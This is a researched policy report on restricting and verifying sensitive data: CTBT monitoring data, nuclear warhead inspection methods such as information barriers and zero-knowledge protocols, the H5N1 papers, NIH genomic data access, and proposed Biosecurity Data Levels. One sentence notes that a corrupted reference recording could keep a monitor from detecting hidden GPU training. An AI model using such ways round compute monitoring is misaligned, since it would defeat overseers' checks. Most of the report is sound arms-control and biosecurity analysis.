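Researchers can apply for the treaty data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre. Access is free, but it generally goes to organisations and not to individuals. The applicant describes the project and says which data it needs, and staff aim to reply within two to four weeks. If they approve, the organisation and everyone taking part sign a confidentiality contract. The conditions are on the CTBTO's *vDec* page:

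- Researchers receive only the data they need, for a limited period and area.
- No more than three named people may request data under one contract, and they must state their nationalities.
- They may not pass the data on or publish it in raw form, though they may publish their findings.

The policy behind these contracts, the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), also requires researchers to submit each publication or presentation in advance. It counts as approved if the CTBTO doesn't object within five working days. Access ends with the contract. The policy also withholds the bulletins in which the CTBTO applies its event-screening criteria, so outsiders can use this route to study the signals but not to check how the CTBTO screens events.

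These rules suit a geophysicist with a well-defined project, but anyone who wants to check a published result would need a separate contract to see the same recordings. The rules also make it hard to build a public test set for new detection methods.

Tsunami warning centres are an exception. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, member countries agreed that the organisation could send data from selected stations directly to these centres. The centres have standing agreements and receive the data as it arrives, because reviewing a research proposal first would delay warnings.

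Some host countries have made data from their own stations public. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* reports that data from all the ocean-listening stations on Australian, British and US territory have been freely available since 2014. It also lists open seismic stations that can serve as limited substitutes for closed ones.

### What outsiders could establish about North Korea

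North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was small, probably less than 1 kiloton, but an open station at Mudanjiang in north-eastern China, about 370 kilometres away, recorded it. Seismologists at Columbia University compared the P-waves with the slower S-waves, which tend to be weaker in explosions, and found that the signal resembled an explosion rather than the region's earthquakes. Anyone with the same public recordings could repeat the analysis without having to trust a government's claims.

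Seismic data could not show that the explosion was nuclear. That evidence came from radioactive xenon, which a treaty station at Yellowknife in Canada detected about two weeks later. Outsiders have far fewer open sources for such measurements than for seismic data.

Open recordings have also helped seismologists challenge an accusation. In 2015, two researchers argued that a very small event in May 2010 had been a secret North Korean test. Another group, including Paul Richards, later examined more recordings and concluded that the event was more like an earthquake. Such cases may become more common near the test site, because the explosions there have triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since 2017 (Starr, 2026, *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017*).

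### Whether to open the treaty data

The treaty organisation itself gives one of the main arguments for wider access. Its presentation *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* says that outside research improves the methods for separating explosions from noise, and that data quality rises when many scientists examine the recordings. Public data would also help people judge accusations of secret testing, for which they otherwise have only the governments' accounts. For example, the United States has accused Russia and China of such tests, and both deny it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

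Publishing the data would show countries what the stations can and cannot detect, but this would probably do little to help them hide a test, because China, Russia and the United States have all signed the treaty and already receive the raw data. The restrictions keep the data from the public and from the few countries that have not signed, such as North Korea.

A better reason for caution is that publication could make host countries less willing to take part. They own the stations, and some may have agreed to share data only with other governments. A sensitive station might pick up military activity unrelated to nuclear testing, and a host that objected to publication could delay its data or stop sending it. Amateurs could also mistake an earthquake or a mine blast for a test and cause a diplomatic row. Releasing the data after a delay might ease some of these worries, but it would be little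 help while an accusation was still in dispute.

Research on nuclear tests can be sensitive even without secret data. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). A US senator says Chen is wrongfully detained.

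The data matter more because the treaty is not yet in force. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but the treaty cannot take effect until several other countries ratify it, including the United States and China. Until then, the monitoring system operates provisionally, and no country can use the treaty to demand an on-site inspection. In August 2026, the European Union urged the remaining countries to ratify as funding problems threatened the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

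## Nuclear warhead inspection: measuring without revealing the design

Seismic stations detect a bomb only when it explodes. To check that a country is dismantling its warheads, inspectors would have to measure intact ones at close range, which could reveal the warheads' design, among a state's most closely guarded secrets. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and attributing an agreed number of warheads to each. That method would not work for a treaty that also limited warheads in storage.

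### What a radiation spectrum reveals

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays, and each isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic weight) emits them at its own set of energies. A germanium detector records a spectrum, a count of rays at each energy, with peaks that identify the isotopes. Peaks from plutonium-239 or uranium-235 are strong evidence of a warhead, because ordinary objects contain almost none of either.

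The heights of the peaks reveal more. Most materials absorb low-energy gamma rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the relative heights depend on what the rays have passed through. Uranium-235 emits strongly at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and rays of that energy travel on average only 0.36 millimetres through uranium before they are lost. The share that gets through one millimetre is:

e^(−1/0.36) ≈ 6 per cent

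A strong peak at 186 keV therefore means there is very little heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. With enough peaks, an analyst can begin to estimate the amounts and thicknesses of the materials inside, which is design information.

### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental organisation, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran, who led the American team, reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev overruled strenuous objections from the director of a weapons laboratory. The US government also opposed the visit, partly because its navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to board American ships (Cochran, *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*,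 1989).

The team placed a germanium detector on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Cochran recalls that a KGB officer stood over them to enforce a ten-minute limit, and that they collected 24 minutes of data by adding set-up and calibration periods. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026), Fetter, another member of the team, remembers the limit as five minutes. The detector counted 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead and 36 above the empty tube beside it.

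*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, by Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, reported the results in *Science* in May 1990. It included the spectrum, the energy and strength of each significant peak, and the detector's efficiency, so other scientists could repeat the analysis. The peaks showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which the team could probably have identified from 4 metres away. They also showed traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made its weapons uranium partly from used reactor fuel. Nobody needed this information about Soviet industry to confirm that the missile was nuclear.

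### How much the published spectrum gave away

Fetter and colleagues checked whether their own data revealed the warhead's design. They modelled the warhead as a hollow plutonium sphere inside layers of other materials, then adjusted the sphere and layers until the model reproduced the 14 plutonium peaks. Many combinations fit, because a change in one value could offset a change in another. The plutonium could weigh from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the estimated thickness of the explosive varied more than threefold. They concluded that readings from a few positions, lasting less than an hour, could not reveal sensitive details. But the data ruled out the first arrangement of plutonium and uranium they tried, so the spectrum held at least some information about the design.

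Russian weapons laboratories disputed the conclusion, according to Cochran. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had a library of real US warhead designs, which the team lacked, and could search it for the design that best fitted the published spectrum. Cochran was told that they had worked out the warhead's general type. He thought this interesting but harmless to Soviet security. The story is second-hand, but it suggests that a better-informed reader might extract a secret from published data even if the researchers who released it could not.

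Cochran wrote in 1989 that a series of measurements a few centimetres apart might also have shown whether the weapon had two stages and how far apart they were. Fetter and colleagues suggested that future inspectors use a detector that records only a few narrow energy bands, enough to identify the materials. They noted that keeping the data confidential would prevent other countries from using it to build weapons, but the inspecting country would still have it.

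### Attributes and templates

Weapons laboratories have developed two main ways to inspect a warhead. The first, attribute inspection, tests whether the item has agreed properties. AVNG, a system that Russian scientists built with support from US laboratories, tested whether the item contained plutonium, whether there were more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The *Slava* warhead would probably have passed, since every model that fitted the data had at least 3 kilograms of plutonium and the estimated ratio was about 0.04.

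A template inspection compares the item with a recording from another item that both sides accept as genuine. The two sides have to agree on how closely the two must match, but not on what the recording implies about mass or isotopes. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that templates in Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) use only 16 numbers, each covering one band of gamma-ray energy. In a blind trial, another American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

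| | Attributes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| What the item must match | Agreed limits, such as a minimum mass | A recording from a trusted item |
| Secret data stored between inspections | None | The template |
| Can identify the type of warhead | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Other objects may meet the limits | The trusted item may be false |

Once the two sides have agreed on the limits, the host (the country that owns the warheads) knows exactly how much material it could divert without failing the test (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, 2012). With a 2-kilogram minimum, an item that should contain 4 kilograms would still pass after losing almost half. The inspector also has to measure an item without fully knowing how its parts are arranged. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche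 and Kirchner, 2014) examines this difficulty.

Templates are generally harder to cheat. Fetter preferred them, but said in the interview that "the template had a lot of information embedded in it" and that protecting this information was the problem. Partly for that reason, most research moved to attribute measurements in the 1990s. One intended use was at Mayak, a Russian store for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but inspectors never used them there because Russia decided to store only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified forms.

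### From detector to yes or no

Both methods need an information barrier, equipment that takes the sensitive measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed answer. With AVNG's three attributes, an inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The host places the item, in a closed container, beside a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter.
2. The instruments send their readings to a computer in a sealed enclosure, which the inspector cannot look into during the measurement.
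3. The computer calculates the mass and the isotope ratio and compares them with the agreed limits.
4. A green light comes on if the item passes and a red one if it fails.

An item with 3 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.06 would produce the same green light as one with 5 kilograms and a ratio of 0.04. In a template inspection, the computer would compare the new reading with the stored one and report only whether they match.

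The host must be sure that the equipment reveals nothing except the colour of the light, whether through a hidden transmitter or a side channel the designers overlooked. The inspector must be sure that the light depends on the measurement and that no trapdoor makes the system pass false items. Each side can examine the equipment, but the other may then wonder whether it was tampered with during the examination. The inspector has more reason to worry about tampering because the host usually keeps the equipment between inspections.

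Designers have found partial remedies. AVNG has an open mode and a secure mode, and its builders demonstrated both on plutonium reference samples to an American and Russian audience in Russia in 2009. A later American system used ordinary commercial parts, bought blind and selected at random, which makes it harder to tamper in advance with the parts that will be used. Yan and Glaser still describe hidden trapdoors and leaks as serious obstacles to adopting information barriers.

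Even with trustworthy equipment, a host could pass any number of fake warheads if the trusted item used to make the template were a matching fake. Similarly, a corrupted reference recording can prevent a monitor from detecting hidden training on a GPU. The usual proposal is to choose the trusted item at random from warheads on deployed missiles, assuming that a country would not arm its own missiles with fakes. Both sides would have to guard the item, or the template made from it, for as long as the agreement lasted.

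### Research without classified data

Scientists outside the weapons laboratories had no real warhead designs to work with. For the study that became *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), American and Soviet researchers therefore drew up four hypothetical designs meant to cover the range of real ones. They could then calculate how far away a detector would work, and publish everything, without either government releasing a secret.

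The *Slava* measurements tested this approach on a real warhead. Many of the American scientists expected a strong signal from uranium-238 and little from uranium-235, based on the notional designs and the open literature, but they found the reverse. The study's basic conclusions about detection held up, according to Cochran, but its four designs had not covered the first real warhead measured in public. In 2011 Cochran said the *Slava* spectrum was still the only unclassified one from a nuclear warhead, so open researchers had only one real case to check their models against.

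British and Norwegian scientists tested an information barrier on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium. They could therefore try out the equipment and procedures without discussing anything classified. But these isotopes each produce only a few strong peaks, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the barrier would analyse the crowded spectrum of a real weapon.

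Laboratories with access to secret material have filled some of this gap. Sandia's staff, for example, tested TRIS on real weapons and components at the Pantex plant in Texas. Outsiders can read that TRIS reliably identified the weapons and components, but they cannot check the data. Yan and Glaser propose a Universal Test Object that every country could measure, which would at least let researchers compare systems on the same item.

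### A measurement that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to inspect warheads without the information barrier. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their earlier conference paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs, and Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth. If those two buckets hold equal totals, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags matched, but he doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

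In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the item, and a row of detectors behind it counts how many get through at each position. Those counts would form an image of the inside, rather like an X-ray, so the protocol ensures that nobody ever sees them:

1. The two sides agree on a maximum count, N_max, which each detector would record if nothing stood in the beam.
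2. The host, working alone, exposes several sets of detectors to neutrons in advance. Each detector starts with a preload equal to N_max minus the number of neutrons that the trusted item would let through at that position.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the trusted item and which goes behind the item under inspection.
4. The beam is switched on, and the new counts add to the preloads.
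5. Both sides read the totals. If the items are identical and the host has been honest, every detector shows about N_max.

In an example with three detectors and an N_max of 1,000, the genuine item lets 600 neutrons through the middle and the altered one lets through 750.

| Position | Neutrons through genuine item | Preload | Total with genuine item | Total with altered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
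| Left | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Right | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Counts of 1,000 typically vary by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance. With a genuine item, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere, the same as an empty beam would have produced.

The random variation must not reveal anything either. The preload and the new count both vary by chance, and for counts of this kind the variance equals the average. If N_ref is the number of neutrons that get through the trusted item, the variance of the total is:

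(N_max − N_ref) + N_ref = N_max

The variance of the total count is the same at every position, whatever is inside the item. If the host could set each preload to an exact number, only the variance from the measurement itself would remain. The totals would then vary more behind the thinner parts of the warhead, and an inspector with enough repeat readings could reconstruct the image.

The inspector's random choice is what deters cheating. A host could prepare a preload to match a fake, but the inspector might put that set behind the trusted item, where the totals would come out wrong. With one trusted item and one fake, the host has a one-in-two chance of getting through a round, if the inspector notices every mismatch. Its chance of surviving five rounds is (1/2)⁵, about 3 per cent. With ten items, including the trusted one, and a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host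 would get through a single round with a probability of at most:

1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 19 per cent

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) give that figure in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* and think it may be enough to deter a host.

### Tests on metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues also tried the method in a laboratory, using a pattern of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead. They used seven bubble detectors, in which neutrons create small bubbles that a person can count from a photograph. The detectors have no electronics, so there is no circuit for the host to tamper with or the inspector to bug.

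With an identical set of cubes, the bubble counts varied around the maximum of 1,191 as chance would predict. The researchers then altered the pattern in four ways, and three of the changes were unmistakable. The fourth, replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one, produced a mismatch that would arise by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. For a difference this small, the researchers suggest repeating the test or using a stricter criterion.

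The experiment used one beam energy and one viewing angle, and the cubes contained no uranium or plutonium. A real inspection would need several energies and angles, because two different objects can look alike from one side. Philippe and colleagues say the method still needs tests with nuclear materials and higher bubble counts.

### Objections from Sandia

A panel of mostly Sandia researchers, with expertise in radiation detectors, cryptography and arms control, reviewed the 2014 proposal. Their main objection, set out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), is that the test shows only that the items are alike. If none of them is a proven warhead, they could all be empty containers. Like any template method, the protocol therefore needs a trusted warhead, but that warhead must be physically present at every inspection, whereas a stored template can be kept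 in a sealed box and used instead.

The panel also worried about failed tests. A cryptographer can repeat a zero-knowledge exchange thousands of times with little effort, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and a failure can expose the secret. If the beam never came on in the example above, the detectors would show their preloads of 700, 400 and 200, and the inspector could subtract these from 1,000 to get the complete image. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal its edges, and a tiny error repeated at every inspection could gradually do the same. Philippe and colleagues would have both sides monitor the beam and would keep the detectors covered until the exposure ends, which should prevent the worst case but not the gradual leak.

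Marleau and colleagues thought the inspector's late choice of detectors and items was valuable in its own right, since other inspection methods could use it too. They also liked that the detectors would no longer contain anything secret after a successful test, so the host could hand them over for examination. This makes the detectors easier to check than an information barrier.

### Later proposals

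Several groups have since tried to keep the secret out of the data by other physical means. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a physical version of a cryptographic hash that needs no electronics or software. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host makes a filter of secret composition and places it in the beam with the item, so the detector records only their combined effect. Inspectors would first obtain a genuine weapon by visiting a missile base unannounced and choosing one at random. This answers the Sandia panel's main objection if a government would ever allow the visit and let inspectors help guard the weapon afterwards.

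*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* addresses trust in the detectors. In its design, the inspector makes the bubble detectors, each with a random internal structure that scatters laser light in a way nobody can copy. This lets the inspector recognise them later, and the host may take some apart to check that they contain nothing harmful.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a 2025 proposal, deals with warhead declarations rather than radiation measurements. Countries would use hashes to commit to their declarations, as data-centre operators might do with their records. The proposal combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country would have to rely entirely on the other's cryptography.

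## Biological data: the H5N1 papers and controlled access

Governments negotiating warhead inspections can decide what an inspector may see before anyone takes a measurement. In 2011, the US government had to decide who could see the details of two bird-flu experiments after the researchers had finished them and sent the results to journals. It tried to limit the sensitive details to vetted readers but gave up within about four months. Other holders of biological data have used controlled access for years, with mixed results.

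### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

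The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises NIH, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the papers without certain details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted health officials to know the virus could acquire this ability, which had been uncertain, but feared that the full papers would help someone make a dangerous strain. The recommendation was not binding, but according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back. Fouchier and Kawaoka criticised the request but complied.

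### Why vetted readers never got the details

The plan was to remove the details, but US officials also said they would find a way to give them to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need. This required deciding who would hold the details, who would qualify to receive them and how to stop recipients from passing them on. No such arrangement existed yet at the end of March 2012. The board called the need for one "critical" and noted that many of the unanswered questions were legal.

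One legal problem was the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release any document they hold to anyone who requests it, unless an exemption applies. An unclassified copy of the details in a government office was not clearly exempt. Classifying the details would have exempted them, but it would also have kept them from most of the foreign health officials who were supposed to receive them.

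US export rules also made it legally simpler to publish the details of the H5N1 research to everyone than to send them only to selected people. The rules cover information as well as goods, but they exclude research results that scientists publish or intend to publish. Details deliberately held back could lose that exclusion, and sending them abroad might then require a licence. Many of the people who needed the details were abroad, because H5N1 was circulating in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam.

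In February 2012, a panel convened by the World Health Organization supported full publication, MDedge reported. Most of the panel's members were flu specialists, who stood to gain more from the details than most people.

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and considered unpublished data and security information. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. For Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

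The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. They also thought the findings could help health officials judge which viruses in nature were becoming more dangerous, and that withholding them might damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough for health officials to use the findings soon. Both groups had read the same manuscripts and wanted a controlled-access system for this kind of research.

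The board said it changed its mind mainly because of the new information. Kawaoka thought a better understanding of the public-health benefits had also influenced the decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. There was also no way to reach only vetted readers, so members had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one, which may have swayed some votes.

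*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board urged funders to look for such problems early in a project rather than waiting until a manuscript is ready to publish. A US policy released the same week required early review of federally funded work on H5N1 and certain other dangerous agents.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export. European Union rules required a licence to send certain technology related to dangerous pathogens out of the EU, with exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. The government decided that neither exemption covered the manuscript. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012.

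Erasmus Medical Center argued in court that the paper had not needed a licence. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding that question. The public-domain exemption is of little use to an author submitting a new paper, because the paper normally becomes public only after the author has sent it to a journal, often in another country.

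### How NIH controls access to human genomes

While officials struggled with the flu papers, NIH was already vetting researchers who wanted human genetic data. Since 2007, it has controlled access to this data through a database called dbGaP. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, counted 28 NIH repositories with genomic data on individuals, 21 of which restrict access. Researchers remove names and other identifiers before submitting data, but NIH accepts that someone with advanced methods might still identify a participant. Participants may also have agreed only to certain uses of their data.

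An application goes through several stages, described in NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* and NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026):

1. A senior researcher with a permanent post describes the project and chooses the datasets. Students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply, though they may work on the project under someone who can.
2. A signing official, who can legally bind the researcher's institution, reviews and co-signs the application.
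3. A data access committee of federal employees checks that the project fits the limits on each dataset. If participants agreed only to cancer research, for example, the committee should reject a study of intelligence. It may also ask for changes.
4. An approved researcher gets access for one year, then reports on the work and either renews or closes the project.

To guard against simple impersonation, NIH's guidebook for repository managers requires them to reject applications from personal email addresses, such as Gmail accounts. The guidebook also requires a written procedure for freedom-of-information requests. A 2016 law allows the government to refuse such requests for research data that could identify a participant, a protection the flu papers lacked.

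The committee has a fairly well-defined task, which is mostly to compare a proposed use with the uses that participants agreed to. A committee controlling access to the flu details would have had to judge whether an applicant might want to cause harm, which is much harder to tell from a form.

### Waiting times and duties

NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, and its committees approve around 78 per cent. The available figures for waiting times are old. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a survey from 2014, 30 of 80 dbGaP users said their first application had taken less than three months, and another 30 said three to four. In *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019) reported that a simple application for controlled data usually took their group two to three months, and a complicated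 one up to six. Their figures cover several data providers and include reviews by their own university's lawyers, so NIH's committees did not cause all of the delay.

The user agreement, the NIH Data Use Certification, forbids researchers from identifying participants, selling the data or passing it to anyone outside the approved project. NIH publishes each approved researcher's name, institution and project summary, which lets participants and other scientists see who is using the data. The institution must notify NIH of any breach within 24 hours and send a written report within three working days. NIH can suspend or revoke access to all of its controlled genomic datasets.

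Since 25 January 2025, users have also had to attest that their computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard, as Emory University's *Securing NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* explains. But an institution that does not yet fully comply can still sign the attestation if it has a plan to fix the gaps, according to University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025).

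### What the violation record can show

By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*:

38 / 42,292 ≈ 0.09 per cent

GAO obtained a later list of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite the database, which GAO did not regard as a security matter. Seven involved research outside the approved project, and another seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. In three cases, unapproved people gained access. NIH imposed penalties for eight of the 40 and often imposed none when researchers reported a problem themselves and quickly fixed it.

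These numbers are reassuring only if NIH finds most violations, and there is reason to doubt that it does. It learned of the 40 violations from researchers' annual reports, self-reports and whistleblowers. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or locked the server room. If the 78 per cent approval rate held in 2023, the committees approved about 36,800 requests that year, nearly as many as in the entire period to July 2018. Yet the number of known violations hardly grew. Researchers may have become more careful, or NIH may be finding a smaller share of violations.

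NIH watches users more closely in its All of Us programme, which collects genomes and health records from volunteers across the United States. Researchers have to analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform, which raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data. The programme also carries out random audits and bars users from publishing results that describe fewer than 20 participants. An audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) still found weaknesses in how the programme limited access, and NIH accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations.

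### Countries of concern and the new rules

In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in those countries from its controlled data altogether, starting 4 April 2025.

Researchers in these countries had made about 7 per cent of the requests in 2023, almost all of them from China, and the committees had approved them at about the same rate as other requests. None of the 40 violations involved these countries. But NIH told GAO that a few applications had raised doubts about the applicants' identities, and that it could not thoroughly check more than 2,500 such requests a year. Banning countries takes much less work than vetting each applicant, but it shuts out many honest researchers and will not stop a government that can recruit someone at an American university.

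In September 2025, NIH (2025) set common security and operating standards for its controlled repositories, with deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026. The timetable slipped, and slides from NIH (2026) give dates in January and April 2026, with the last group of standards due that autumn.

In a draft policy of December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed extending controlled access to more kinds of human data, including facial images and individual results from clinical trials. To count as controlled, a repository would have to do more than register users. It would have to review each request in advance, check the applicant's identity, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a recognised security standard. The consultation ended on 18 March 2026, and NIH has published the responses as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). AMIA (2026), a medical informatics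 association, warned that rigid security standards would burden institutions that have few resources and asked NIH to allow responsible international work.

### GISAID: named users and disputed suspensions

Access to GISAID, a database of virus sequences, is much less restricted, and no committee reviews each project. The database opened in 2008, after Indonesia had stopped sharing flu samples, fearing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, to try to collaborate with those laboratories, and not to share the data with anyone who has not registered.

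These terms protect the contributors' interests but do little to prevent misuse. They seem to have made laboratories more willing to share quickly. In January 2020 Chinese scientists used GISAID to release some of the first genomes of the COVID-19 virus, and the database now holds more than 15 million. But people who reuse the data cannot publish the sequences alongside their results, so anyone who wants to check the work also has to register.

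The terms have also caused disputes, because GISAID itself decides who has broken them. In early 2023, an international group of scientists found genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to the first known COVID-19 cases. Chinese researchers had uploaded the data and later had it withdrawn. When the international group published an analysis that March, GISAID accused its members of breaking the terms and suspended several of them. The group replied that it had offered to collaborate with the Chinese researchers. GISAID soon restored the suspended members' access, but a suspension can stop a scientist's work overnight, and no independent body hears appeals. Other users have complained that they could not find out who had decided to suspend them, or why.

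### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some data about viruses under five Biosecurity Data Levels, to keep AI models from learning enough to help design a virus that could cause a pandemic. The levels would apply only to new data, regardless of who paid for it, whereas many US research rules bind only those who take government money.

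| Level | New data covered | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as the species they infect | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
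| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would analyse the data on the holder's machines, in a trusted research environment that releases only checked results. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying health records, already works this way. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody has shown this approach can handle training large AI models.

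The case for restriction rests partly on experiments with two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain virus data out of training, and the models did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting others it had not seen.

That result supports the idea that data matter, but it also shows the limits of the plan, because anyone can still download public virus sequences and add them to an open model. The levels could therefore help most with data that are still scarce, such as detailed measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially important. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive,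 and that the levels would need revision if this worked broadly.

### Objections to the levels

One concern is that access controls could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that praises the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but in the first days scientists may not know whether a few strange cases are the start of one.

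The amount of data affected is also uncertain. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the researchers behind the levels, puts it at about 1 per cent of biological data. The share would be far larger for scientists who study viruses, because level 1 covers new sequences from almost every virus except those that infect bacteria and similar microbes. Many of these scientists now routinely post sequences openly.

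The definitions are vague too. Each level above 0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules for using the same phrase because it leaves scientists guessing. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into precise rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

They have also tried to avoid the problems of NIH's access committees, which scientists have accused of making slow, arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Their system would guarantee a decision by a fixed date and allow appeals to an independent body. It would also keep enforcement away from the agencies that fund the research, which they consider too close to the scientists. Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, and they want Congress to help pay for them. Some of the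 proposed security tools are immature; for example, hidden marks meant to trace a leaked dataset to its source may not survive editing. The scheme would also fail in the long run if other countries with large biology laboratories published the same kinds of data openly.

### Where the proposal stands

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues brought the idea to a wider audience in February with *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*. The Axios article *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. This seems to overstate their support. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference to prevent harmful uses of AI such as developing bioweapons. Endorsing data controls in general is a weaker commitment than supporting five particular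 levels.

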